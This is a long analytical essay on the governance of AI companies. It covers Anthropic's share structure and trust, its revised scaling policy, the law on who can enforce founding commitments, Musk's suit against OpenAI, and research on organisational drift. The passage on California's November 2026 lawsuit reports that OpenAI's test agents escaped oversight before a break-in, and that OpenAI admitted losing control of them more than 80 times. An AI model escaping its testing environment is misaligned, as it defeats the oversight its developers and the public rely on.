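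The founders can use this power only if most of them agree. Otherwise, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the public's, which is the only time outside shareholders have real influence. For example, if Class A holders favour a proposal by 70 to 30 and the founders are split three against three, with one undecided, the Class F votes also divide 70 to 30 and the proposal passes.

### If the trust and the founders disagree

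If Anthropic's founders wanted to release a model that the trustees considered too dangerous to sell, the trustees could not forbid it. Under the prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has an explicit right to halt a release, so on this point OpenAI's rules are stronger.

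The trustees would have to work through directors. If the four directors they choose voted together, they could outvote the other three and instruct or replace the chief executive, unless the decision needed a supermajority of the board. But directors must use their own judgement, and the trustees can only choose and remove them. It is also unclear whether the question would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said he had not seen "any explicit mandate" that would require it. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes him calling the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

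If the founders lost the vote, they could not dismiss the trust's directors through a general shareholder vote. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the employees would probably decide the outcome. They could do so by voting, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave to defeat their board in 2023. To stop the founders, the trustees would first need to persuade the employees, but they have no obvious way to talk to them except through the company's managers.

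If the founders instead wanted to hold back a profitable model, outside shareholders could not outvote them, and the trust would have little reason to oppose them.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use the company's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set a deadline of 27 February, and Amodei publicly refused the day before. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, a label meant mainly for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth acted under two laws, according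 to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

The contract was a small part of Anthropic's business, but the designation threatened much more because it pressured every military contractor to drop Claude. Anthropic told a court that it might lose billions of dollars in revenue that year. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

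Few AI companies have faced so clear a test of whether they would keep a commitment that hurt them, and Anthropic passed. The refusal also attracted new users and pleased employees whom rivals were trying to hire, but Anthropic could not have counted on these commercial benefits when it refused, or known that it would win in court.

*The Trust*, an anonymous essay, notes that Anthropic never refused to work with the military. It refused two specific uses, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which is a narrower position than its admirers sometimes suppose. Claude was already running on classified networks. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly because he considered current AI too unreliable for them, and he allowed that such weapons might one day be necessary for national defence. This limit could therefore expire as the technology improves, without Anthropic breaking a promise.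 He considered mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values, so that objection should last longer.

The strongest pressure on Anthropic so far came from a government, and the trust seems to have played no visible part in resisting it. Its designers built it to resist pressure from investors. Amodei and his colleagues resisted the government because they wanted to, which is evidence about the founders more than about the governance structure they created.

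### The promise to pause

In the same week, Anthropic weakened a promise that had once distinguished it from its competitors. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted AI systems into safety levels by how dangerous they could be and required protections for each level, such as security strong enough to keep thieves from copying the model. Anthropic promised that if its models became more capable before the matching protections were ready, it would pause training until they were, regardless of what anyone else was doing.

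The third version of the policy, dated 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional promise. It separates the measures Anthropic will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and it moves several of the strictest protections to the second group. Anthropic now says it would delay development if the danger were serious and it had a significant lead over its competitors, but it may continue if it has no such lead.

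Suppose Anthropic finds in testing that a half-trained model could help someone make a biological weapon, and its security team needs six more months to protect the model from thieves. The 2023 policy requires Anthropic to stop training for those six months. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic first considers whether it is well ahead of its rivals, and it can continue training if one is only a few weeks behind. This new condition for pausing is hardest to meet in a close race, when the temptation to skip precautions is greatest.

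Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that a pause by one careful company would let less careful ones set the pace, and could leave the world less safe. It had hoped that governments and competitors would adopt similar rules, but national governments mostly had not. Tests of dangerous abilities had also been less conclusive than it expected, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a list of safety goals that outsiders can judge it against.

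The first reason is serious, and it is close to the argument OpenAI's leaders now make for a joint slowdown. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. Its promise was valuable because it did not depend on what they did, and the company rewrote that promise when models were approaching the levels at which it might have applied. Anthropic's reasons may be sincere, but any company in a race could give similar ones. Anthropic did announce the change openly, and the new reports give outsiders more to criticise than the old policy did.

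The 2023 policy required the board to consult the trust before approving changes, but not to get its consent. Directors the trust had elected were on the board that adopted the new version, so either they agreed with it or they did not think it worth opposing publicly.

Anthropic's decision not to pause in August, when OpenAI did, fits the new text. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A prospectus is meant to describe a business to investors, so little idealism should be expected in it, but those investors will be able to cite it to the company later.

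### Gulf investors and the frontier

Two other changes are harder to judge because Anthropic never wrote down a clear promise. In 2024 it reportedly refused to let Saudi investors buy a block of its shares, citing national security. In July 2025 Wired published a message from Amodei telling staff that Anthropic would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that the region had more than $100 billion to invest and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. He thought it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should profit from it. Qatar's state investment fund joined a funding round that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, helped lead another in February 2026.

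Amodei said he wanted purely financial investments that gave investors no leverage. The new share structure largely achieves this, because no investor can outvote the founders as long as the founders agree with each other. He also worried that a company that comes to expect such money finds it hard to refuse the next request, which no class of shares can prevent.

The other dispute concerns whether Anthropic promised not to push AI forward. In a March 2023 essay, the company said it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and held it back until the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, said in 2024 that Amodei had told him Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a product launch. Other people in the field remembered hearing similar assurances.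 By then Anthropic had released Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed every rival on most standard tests.

Anthropic never published the commitment that Moskovitz described, and it was telling other investors something quite different. According to TechCrunch, in a spring 2023 pitch Anthropic described plans for a model ten times more capable than the best then available, and predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead to catch. If Anthropic did make a private promise, it lasted about three years at most, because the prospectus is incompatible with it. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic describes its core plan there as having AI improve AI, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed.

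In these cases, as in the change to its scaling policy, Anthropic gave up some caution to stay at the frontier, where its founders believe it has to be to do any good. It held firm against the Pentagon, but doing so lost it money and goodwill without obviously threatening its position at the frontier.

### What the listing changes

The public offering raised about $81 billion, and a private sale to seven technology companies brought the total to about $107 billion. After the banks bought extra shares, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion. According to the prospectus, the new public shareholders will generally be unable to change the result of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

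Anthropic's suppliers may matter more. Five of the seven private buyers sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. Their shares carry no general vote, but Zinner points out that their contracts set the conditions under which Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. He has no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to influence the company.

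Anthropic's spending commitments could push it towards faster releases, whoever holds the votes. It has about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, including the $417 billion of future leases that Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. The money from the listing would cover more than a year of those bills, so in the short run Anthropic can afford to delay a model. Over ten years it can pay only if sales grow enormously, so even a founder who cares nothing for the share price will still need to increase sales.

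Anthropic also put 5 percent of its stock, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund that can make donations or support the mission in other ways. Like the OpenAI Foundation's billions, the fund does not change who decides which models to release.

### As the founders leave

The founders lose their share of the vote once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days. Until then, each departure can reduce the number needed to control that share, from four of the seven founders to two of the last three. Two people could then direct 50.1 percent of the vote at one of the most valuable companies in the world, even if they had come to care mostly about growth. Hassabis's change of mind about military work at DeepMind suggests that this is a realistic danger.

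Once the share is gone, Class A holders will elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The board will then have three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so a hostile investor could not replace all of those directors at once. The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, and the trust's character will matter far more than it does today. By then, the founders may have chosen neither its members nor the people who appointed them. Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share passing to someone indifferent to the mission. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit.

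Anthropic will probably need a new chief executive before any of this happens. The trust's directors could have the deciding votes on that appointment, which may be the most important use they ever make of their majority. They have not yet had to choose one. Dario Amodei has led the company since 2021, and his sister Daniela is its president. When Anthropic went public, all seven founders belonged to the company that holds their share.

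## Who can enforce a founding commitment in law?

Unless a court makes them, founders, trustees and directors keep a company's promises only for as long as they want to. A court can act only if someone brings a case, and most people who care about an AI developer's founding commitments have no right to sue. No court is known to have ordered an AI developer to keep a founding commitment.

The right to sue, called standing, depends on what kind of organisation made the promise. The table shows roughly who has standing in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, and Delaware, where both are registered.

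| Who | Against a nonprofit | Against a PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | May sue in California, if the gift had conditions | Nothing as a donor |
| Co-founder | Nothing as a founder, but may sue while a director or officer | Nothing as a founder, but may sue as a shareholder |
| Shareholder | A nonprofit has none | May sue over the balance between profit and purpose, with enough shares |
| Employee | Nothing, unless also an officer | Nothing, unless also a shareholder |
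| Rival | Nothing about the purpose, only claims such as unfair competition | The same |
| State attorney general | May sue to enforce the charitable purpose | No special power over the public benefit, but may enforce agreements and general laws |

Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code lets a charity's directors and officers sue over a breach of its charitable trust. Paul Christiano, as a director of the OpenAI Foundation, could therefore sue his fellow directors if he thought they were neglecting the mission, but he would have to do so while still on the board.

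Rivals have sued OpenAI over trade secrets and competition, not its founding commitments. A federal judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had stolen its trade secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026), and xAI appealed in July (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk's AI business has also pursued antitrust claims over the use of ChatGPT in the iPhone (Law360, *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*). Winning these cases might weaken OpenAI but would not oblige it to benefit humanity.

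### Musk's claims

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and sued in August 2024. In *Musk v. Altman*, he claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI broke it by becoming a closed, for-profit business. He also alleged fraud, based on Altman and Brockman's assurances in 2017 and 2018 that they were committed to the nonprofit. He further claimed unjust enrichment, arguing that they had unfairly kept the benefit of his money. He accused Microsoft of knowingly helping.

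Musk wanted OpenAI to give up $150 billion for the benefit of charity, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) gives the figure as up to $134 billion. He also asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and remove Altman and Brockman.

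Donors seldom succeed when they sue to enforce a founding commitment. "All those cases fail," Brian Quinn, a law professor at Boston College, told Fortune (2024). Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's supreme court allowed people with a "special interest" in the charity, such as its trustees, to sue. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor sue as well. The donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, and alleged that the university had not appointed anyone qualified.

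Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers relied on both cases when OpenAI (2025) asked her to end Musk's suit before trial. In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2026), she held that Musk could sue as the person who created the alleged trust, even though his money reached OpenAI through intermediaries. The ruling was a gain for donors, but other judges need not follow a federal trial judge's reading of California law.

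Musk still had to prove that a trust existed. A gift to a charity can create one only if it is for a specific purpose rather than the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had given on two conditions, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would stay a nonprofit. OpenAI said his gifts were unconditional. When the judge refused to halt the restructuring in March 2025, she called the question of whether a trust existed "a toss-up" (Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). Fortune (2025) reported that she had also strongly indicated she would be inclined to block the plan to end nonprofit control if there was a trust. A one-page gift agreement stating the two conditions might have allowed Musk to prove that there was.

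### The verdict of May 2026

After a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and unanimously found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. Their role was only advisory, but the judge accepted their finding the same day and dismissed his claims (Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft.

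The court did not decide whether OpenAI had breached its founding mission, so neither OpenAI's supporters nor Musk can cite the case as proof of their position. The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. They did not answer whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, or whether anyone had broken it or profited unfairly.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Goldman reports that the judge hinted the appeal would be difficult. When Musk should have known about the change is a question of fact, which appeals courts are reluctant to reopen.

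Musk had three years to sue OpenAI from the time he discovered the breach, or should have. Since he filed in August 2024, he had to show that he could not have known of it before August 2021. Altman had sent him draft terms for the capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk did not answer either time. He argued that OpenAI had changed gradually, and that he understood how much only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion.

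This argument had some merit. Gonzalez Rogers had found no evidence that Altman told Musk in 2019 that OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the new company, or that investors could take more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received its share of the profits. But Musk had publicly complained in September 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI, which makes it hard to believe that he suspected nothing until 2023.

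A short time limit suits a single broken contract better than gradual mission drift. A donor who sues over the first small change has little evidence to show a court, but if she waits until the change is unmistakable, she may be too late to challenge the steps that led to it. California's attorney general has more time, because Section 12596 of the state's Government Code gives him ten years to enforce a charitable trust. In principle, he could challenge the 2019 transfers until 2029.

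### What a PBC's shareholders can do

Under the Delaware Code, shareholders who sue the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) over the balance between profit and purpose must together own at least 2 percent of the company. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough.

At the time of the trial, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so a 2 percent stake was worth about $17 billion. Only a few very large holders, such as the Foundation and Microsoft, could have sued alone. Once a company is listed on a stock market, a moderately rich individual can hold enough shares to sue alone. This has been true of Anthropic since it listed in November. Delaware sets no minimum holding for suits on behalf of an ordinary corporation, so PBC shareholders still face an extra obstacle (Open Casebook).

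The rule gives a shareholder who thinks the directors spend too much on safety the same right to sue as one who thinks they spend too little, and the shareholder who wants less spending would probably have more support among other investors. The July 2026 ruling on PBC directors' duties came from a dispute about investors' money, and no known Delaware judgment yet requires directors to put a public benefit ahead of returns.

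A shareholder who won might not get damages from the directors. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for failings less serious than disloyalty or bad faith, and most companies do. Under the statute, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to strike the required balance has not acted disloyally or in bad faith just by failing to do so, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict. The shareholder's best hope would be an order stopping or reversing a particular decision, such as the sale of a safety research division.

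At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement of its goals for the public benefit, its measures of progress, and "objective factual information" about its success. It does not have to publish the statement unless its own rules require that.

Listing on a stock exchange also brings in securities law, which the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, emphasises in its announcement of a report on AI companies (*Coming Soon*, Lévesque, 2026). Suppose a company states in its prospectus that outside testers will examine every model, and investors later learn that it had stopped letting the testers in. If the share price fell, investors could sue for their losses. A promise to benefit humanity would be much less useful to them, since courts usually consider such language too vague for an investor to rely on. Any compensation would go to the shareholders, not to the people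 the testing was meant to protect.

### Dropping the public benefit, or selling the company

A Delaware public benefit corporation can give up its purpose more easily than it could before 2020. The change then needed approval from two-thirds of the shares, so holders of just over a third could block it. The legislature removed that rule, and once the board proposes the amendment, a simple majority is now enough unless the certificate of incorporation sets a higher threshold.

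At OpenAI, the Foundation's veto over changes to the mission matters more than the general rule. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1 percent could carry an ordinary shareholder vote, but the board would have to propose the change first, and the trust elects most of the directors. The Delaware Code also prevents OpenAI's directors from merging the Foundation into the business, because a nonprofit of its type may not merge with a PBC.

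The duty to balance also changes how directors may answer a takeover offer. Suppose one buyer offers $110 a share for an AI company that is a PBC, and another offers $100 and agrees to keep its independent safety board. An ordinary corporation's directors would normally have to take the $110, but the lenient test for PBCs lets directors choose either offer. So a founder who wants to make sure the safety board survives a sale has to require it in the certificate of incorporation.

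A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors may refuse an offer at any price if accepting it would not serve the mission. OpenAI's board was in that position in February 2025, when a group led by Musk offered $97 billion.

### How the attorneys general could enforce their agreements

State attorneys general have the strongest legal position, since nobody disputes that they may sue to protect a charity's purpose, but they rarely do so. Michael Dorff, a scholar of corporate law, said of OpenAI's restructuring, "What's unusual is that the AG might actually do something about it" (Lovely, *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*).

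Musk asked California's attorney general to sue OpenAI on the state's behalf. The office refused in April 2025 because it did not see how his action would serve the public interest, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). It also worried that he wanted OpenAI's charitable assets for himself, citing his bid for them (PYMNTS). Six months later, the state reached its own agreement with OpenAI.

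If the Safety and Security Committee ordered OpenAI to hold back a model and the company released it anyway, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could ask a court to order OpenAI to comply with the agreement it signed. If the Foundation's directors had done nothing, he could also sue them for neglecting the charity, and a court can remove directors who seriously breach their duties. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could also go to court, though she did not explain how she would deal with a breach when she announced her conditions (Delaware Department of Justice).

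Most breaches would be harder to prove than that one. On safety issues the company's directors are allowed to consider only the mission, but an outsider can't easily know what they considered. If they approve a quick release and the minutes mention only the benefits to humanity, Bonta would need internal messages or a witness to show that they also considered revenue.

The attorneys general also have less leverage now. Until October 2025 they could threaten to oppose a transaction that OpenAI badly wanted, but now they have to threaten a lawsuit, which would take years. It would be awkward for either of them to challenge the recapitalization itself after agreeing not to oppose it.

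Politics will partly determine whether the attorneys general of California and Delaware sue. Voters elect both every four years, and both offices were on the ballot in November 2026. California's agreement binds OpenAI whoever holds the office, but a successor may prefer to spend the office's money on something else. Suing an AI company may be popular, but it may also alarm employers and donors, and Delaware depends heavily on fees from companies that could register in another state.

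Settlements appeal to both sides because they are quick and certain. A settlement with OpenAI might secure better safeguards years before a judgment could. But companies usually settle without admitting fault, so the court would never rule on what a mission to benefit humanity requires, and the next attorney general would have no precedent.

### California's lawsuit of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face break-in. The first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds, the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The suit does not rest on charitable purpose, and Bonta could use both laws against a company that had never made any promise about humanity.

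Bonta first argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public. He alleges that it assured them it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped. He also argues that careless testing endangers everyone who depends on a computer network, which would make it a nuisance in the legal sense. California courts have applied the same law to companies that promoted lead paint. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the risky practices, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

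OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, though it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If he is right about the subpoenas, he would have similar trouble checking whether OpenAI was keeping the 2025 agreement.

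Bonta probably chose these grounds because they are easier to prove. He can try to prove deception by comparing what OpenAI said about its safeguards with what its engineers did, whereas a claim based on charitable purpose would require him to show that the directors had betrayed a mission broad enough to justify many different decisions. Current and former employees can provide evidence of deception, even though most could not sue over the mission themselves. Bonta quotes some of them on the danger of losing control of AI.

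The suit could therefore force OpenAI to be more careful without settling anything about its founding commitments. That may be enough for people who mainly want safe AI. When Musk first went to court, the law professor Tallarita (2024) argued that an enforceable social purpose is very hard to create, and that relying on AI companies to regulate themselves could be a fatal mistake.

### The AI Now report

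All these legal rules raise a more basic question, which is whether a company's structure affects what it does. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, which AI Now published three days after Bonta sued, Lévesque argues that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic "all ultimately move to the beat of the market", whatever their legal form.

Part of her evidence is how much money AI development takes. Anthropic had raised more than $30 billion by September 2025, and it made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A company in that position cannot ignore its investors for long. But these figures measure the pressure on Anthropic, not how it responded, since a company that resisted its investors could have the same accounts. The need for outside capital also cannot be the whole explanation, because Google can pay for AI out of its advertising profits and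 still dropped its pledge on weapons.

Her claim about conduct is too strong. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms even though it expected to lose billions of dollars, and it was still shut out of new defence contracts when Tsiphorah Fried of the Hudson Institute wrote about the dispute. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra weeks before it was due to go on sale. These cases show that financial interest doesn't always win, but they are weak evidence that structure matters, because the companies' leaders made both decisions and nobody is known to have forced them.

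AI Now said in its announcement that structure "alone" does not make companies live up to their missions, and the record in court supports that. But OpenAI's structure mattered in 2025 because it gave two attorneys general the power to threaten the plan to end nonprofit control. xAI did not need any official's approval to stop being a benefit corporation.

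## What do older organisations show about how long founders' aims last?

Courts seldom enforce a founding promise, so its survival depends mostly on the organisation itself. AI developers are too young to show whether founders' aims last for decades, but older companies, political parties and charities are not. Their histories suggest that founders' ways of running an organisation often outlast its original purpose, and that a purpose lasts best when serving it also keeps the organisation going.

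### Imprinting

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that organisations keep features of the period in which they began. Founders have to build with the labour, technology and ideas of their time, so organisations that start in the same years resemble one another. This resemblance can last for generations, because the original form may still work best, people with a stake in it may defend it, or the organisation may face too little competition to have to change.

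Scholars now call this imprinting. In a 2013 review, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik wrote that an organisation takes on features of its surroundings during a short sensitive period and keeps them after the surroundings change. Founders who want their values to last can take some hope from the theory, but it mostly concerns habits and structures. Imprinting could preserve a promise to humanity only once that promise affected whom the company hires and promotes.

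### Drift

Robert Michels, a sociologist and former socialist, thought that idealistic organisations nearly always end up serving their leaders. His main example in *Political Parties* (1911) was Germany's Social Democratic Party. A mass party needs full-time officials, who gain skills, contacts and control of the party's newspapers that ordinary members lack. The members keep re-electing them. The officials' livelihoods depend on the party, so they come to avoid anything that might endanger it, including the revolution it was founded to bring about. Michels called this the "iron law of oligarchy". In 1914 the party's deputies voted to fund the First World War, which many of its supporters saw as a betrayal.

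The iron law of oligarchy does not always hold, though. In 1956 Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described an American printers' union in which two organised parties had competed for office for decades. Its members could replace their leaders because they always had other experienced leaders to choose from.

A purpose can also change because the organisation has achieved it. President Franklin Roosevelt founded a charity in 1938 to fight polio, and it paid for the vaccine that proved effective in 1955. Rather than close, the charity kept its volunteers and its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes, and took up birth defects in 1958. David Sills had observed in *The Volunteers* (1957) how attached its members were to the organisation as well as to its cause. Few people would call this a betrayal, since the charity changed its purpose only after succeeding. An AI developer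 that drops a safety promise before building AGI cannot give that justification.

The polio charity fits both theories. Its structure and methods lasted, as Stinchcombe would expect, while its aim changed.

### Amoral drift

A company can also drift when most of its owners want it to behave well. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) explains how this can happen at a company with many small shareholders.

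Suppose a company with a million shares could raise its value by $10 million by polluting, which would cost its neighbours $50 million. A sole owner who cared as much about the neighbours as about herself would refuse. Now suppose the company has thousands of owners, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers them $10 a share more than the current price. Someone with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. If there is only one chance in 100,000 that her shares decide the outcome, and she feels responsible only for the difference she makes, she weighs $500 of expected harm against the $1,000 and sells. The other shareholders reason the same way, so the bidder takes over the company.

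Directors who foresee such a bid may start polluting first, to keep their company. Many also believe that the law requires them to maximise shareholders' returns, so they may pollute even if no bidder appears. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". According to ProMarket, whether it happens depends on how shareholders think about responsibility. Shareholders who asked what would happen if everyone sold would keep their shares. If shareholders don't think this way, the company has to prevent hostile takeovers, for example by giving some shares extra votes or having a board that shareholders cannot easily replace.

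OpenAI and Anthropic have both limited shareholders' power in such ways. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that they guarded against the wrong people, because "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who also own a stake in future profits, are a greater threat. Unhappy ordinary shareholders can only vote, sue or sell, but researchers can leave and a cloud provider can withhold computing power, either of which could cripple the company. Superstakeholders' shares also give them a reason to favour risk. An employee who earns only a salary wants a stable employer, but one whose shares might make her rich has more to gain from a gamble. Investors valued OpenAI at $29 billion in 2023 and at $80 billion in a share sale the following February, so its staff had a great deal to gain.

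This account fits OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 well, but it makes employees' influence seem more one-sided than it is. Some OpenAI staff signed the letter supporting Altman because they thought a move to Microsoft would be worse for safety. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026 pleased employees who also held valuable shares. Researchers with scarce skills can push a company towards its mission or away from it, depending on what they want besides money.

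The chapter considers tying employees' share awards to safety. A company could grant more shares after three years if it had met its safety goals and avoided accidents. But somebody would have to measure safety, and a board that had drifted from the mission could choose easy goals, so the chapter suggests an outside referee such as Anthropic's trust. Three years is also too short if the harm appears much later, and few recruits would wait decades for their pay. The chapter also considers paying staff and suppliers in cash and borrowing on terms that penalise the company for abandoning its mission. One such loan would turn into shares if the founders gave up the mission, which would reduce everyone else's stake. But lenders would have to accept low returns, and probably too few would do so to fund frontier AI.

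Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought it closer to the kind of company Hart and Zingales had in mind. Its founders hold a majority of the general vote, so a hostile takeover can't cause drift while they stay united. Its suppliers still have the kind of influence that raised concern in the Harvard Law Review.

### What Silicon Valley start-ups did with their founders' plans

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies is one of the few attempts to measure what happens to founders' ideas. It studied 173 young technology companies in Silicon Valley, most in computing, telecommunications, medical technology and semiconductors. Each had at least ten employees, and the typical company was six years old when researchers first visited in 1994 or 1995.

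For *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001), researchers asked a founder of each company what model he or she had originally had in mind for organising it, and asked the current chief executive the same question about the present. Two researchers then independently classified the answers by what was meant to keep employees at the company, how it chose them, and how it controlled their work, which gave 36 possible combinations, of which five stood out.

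| Model | What keeps employees | Whom to hire | How to control work | Share of founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | People with the right skills | Colleagues and culture | 34% |
| Commitment | A family-like bond | People who fit in | Colleagues and culture | 13% |
| Star | Challenging work | People with long-term potential | Professional standards | 11% |
| Autocracy | Money | People with the right skills | Direct oversight | 7% |
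| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | People with the right skills | Formal procedures | 6% |

The other 30 percent or so of founders had plans that fitted none of these.

Founders' models changed quickly. Among the companies that supplied figures on staff turnover, only 44 percent had a chief executive whose model matched the founder's in all three respects. The figure was 57 percent at companies still run by a founder and 23 percent at the others. Keeping a founder in charge may have helped preserve the model, but about four in ten founder-led companies had still changed at least one part of it.

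Changing the model increased staff turnover. The 101 companies with usable figures lost about 13 percent of their staff in an average year. The researchers analysed the square root of the turnover rate, to limit the influence of extreme values. In their simplest estimate, the square root was 2.59 for a company that had changed none of the model's three features, plus 0.66 for each feature changed. That implies annual turnover of about 7 percent (2.59²) in an unchanged company and 21 percent (4.57²) in one that had changed all three. The paper gives the difference as about 4 percentage points rather than 14, because it squares the gap between the two square roots instead of squaring each one first.

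Those who left seem to have been mainly long-serving employees. Companies that had changed their model more had fewer people with at least five years' service and more who had arrived in the past six months, even after the researchers allowed for overall turnover. A similar selective loss of staff may have weakened OpenAI's commitments, but in these companies the change of model probably came before the departures. The researchers could not date the changes, so high turnover might sometimes have caused them. But no one they interviewed described changing a company's model to keep staff from leaving.

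Changing a company's model mattered more than changing its chief executive. Staff turnover rose when the chief executive changed, but the effect largely disappeared once Baron and colleagues took account of changes to the model. In a follow-up, *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) argued that changing the model also endangered a company's survival and growth more than replacing the founder did. A new leader alone did not significantly raise the failure rate, according to a summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007). There is even weak evidence that staff were more likely to leave if the first chief executive changed the model and stayed. Baron and colleagues suggest that such a leader reminds employees of how far the company has strayed. This might apply to OpenAI, which made most of its changes under Altman.

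These results support imprinting in one sense, because founders' models had effects that lasted for years. *The road taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996), an earlier paper from the project, found that companies' early choices about employment strongly shaped their later ones. But these models concerned employment rather than moral purpose. A company could keep its family-like culture while dropping a promise to the public, and its staff might be less likely to leave over the promise than over their own working conditions. The founders were also recalling plans they had made years before, and may have made them sound tidier than they were.

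### Companies owned by foundations

OpenAI's present structure resembles an older one in Denmark, where many companies are owned by industrial foundations, nonprofits that founders usually create by donating shares in a business. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compares 394 such companies with other Danish firms (about 50,000 in any given year) from 2003 to 2012.

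The foundation-owned companies had an estimated 30 percent chance of surviving beyond 40 years, compared with 10 percent for the others. They also borrowed less, and their managers were less likely to leave. After a loss, however, managers were more likely to leave foundation-owned companies than family firms, which suggests that foundations can be patient owners and still act when a company does badly.

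Part of the difference in survival arises because a typical founder might set up the foundation some 30 years after starting the company, so businesses that failed early never had the chance to become foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also looked at companies that had reached the age of 30. By the age of 60, about 30 percent of the foundation-owned companies had gone, compared with 80 percent of the others. At a steady rate, those losses would be about 1.2 percent and 5.2 percent a year. Founders may still have given foundations their strongest businesses. The study also found no clear difference between foundation-owned and family-owned companies in how often they closed or were sold.

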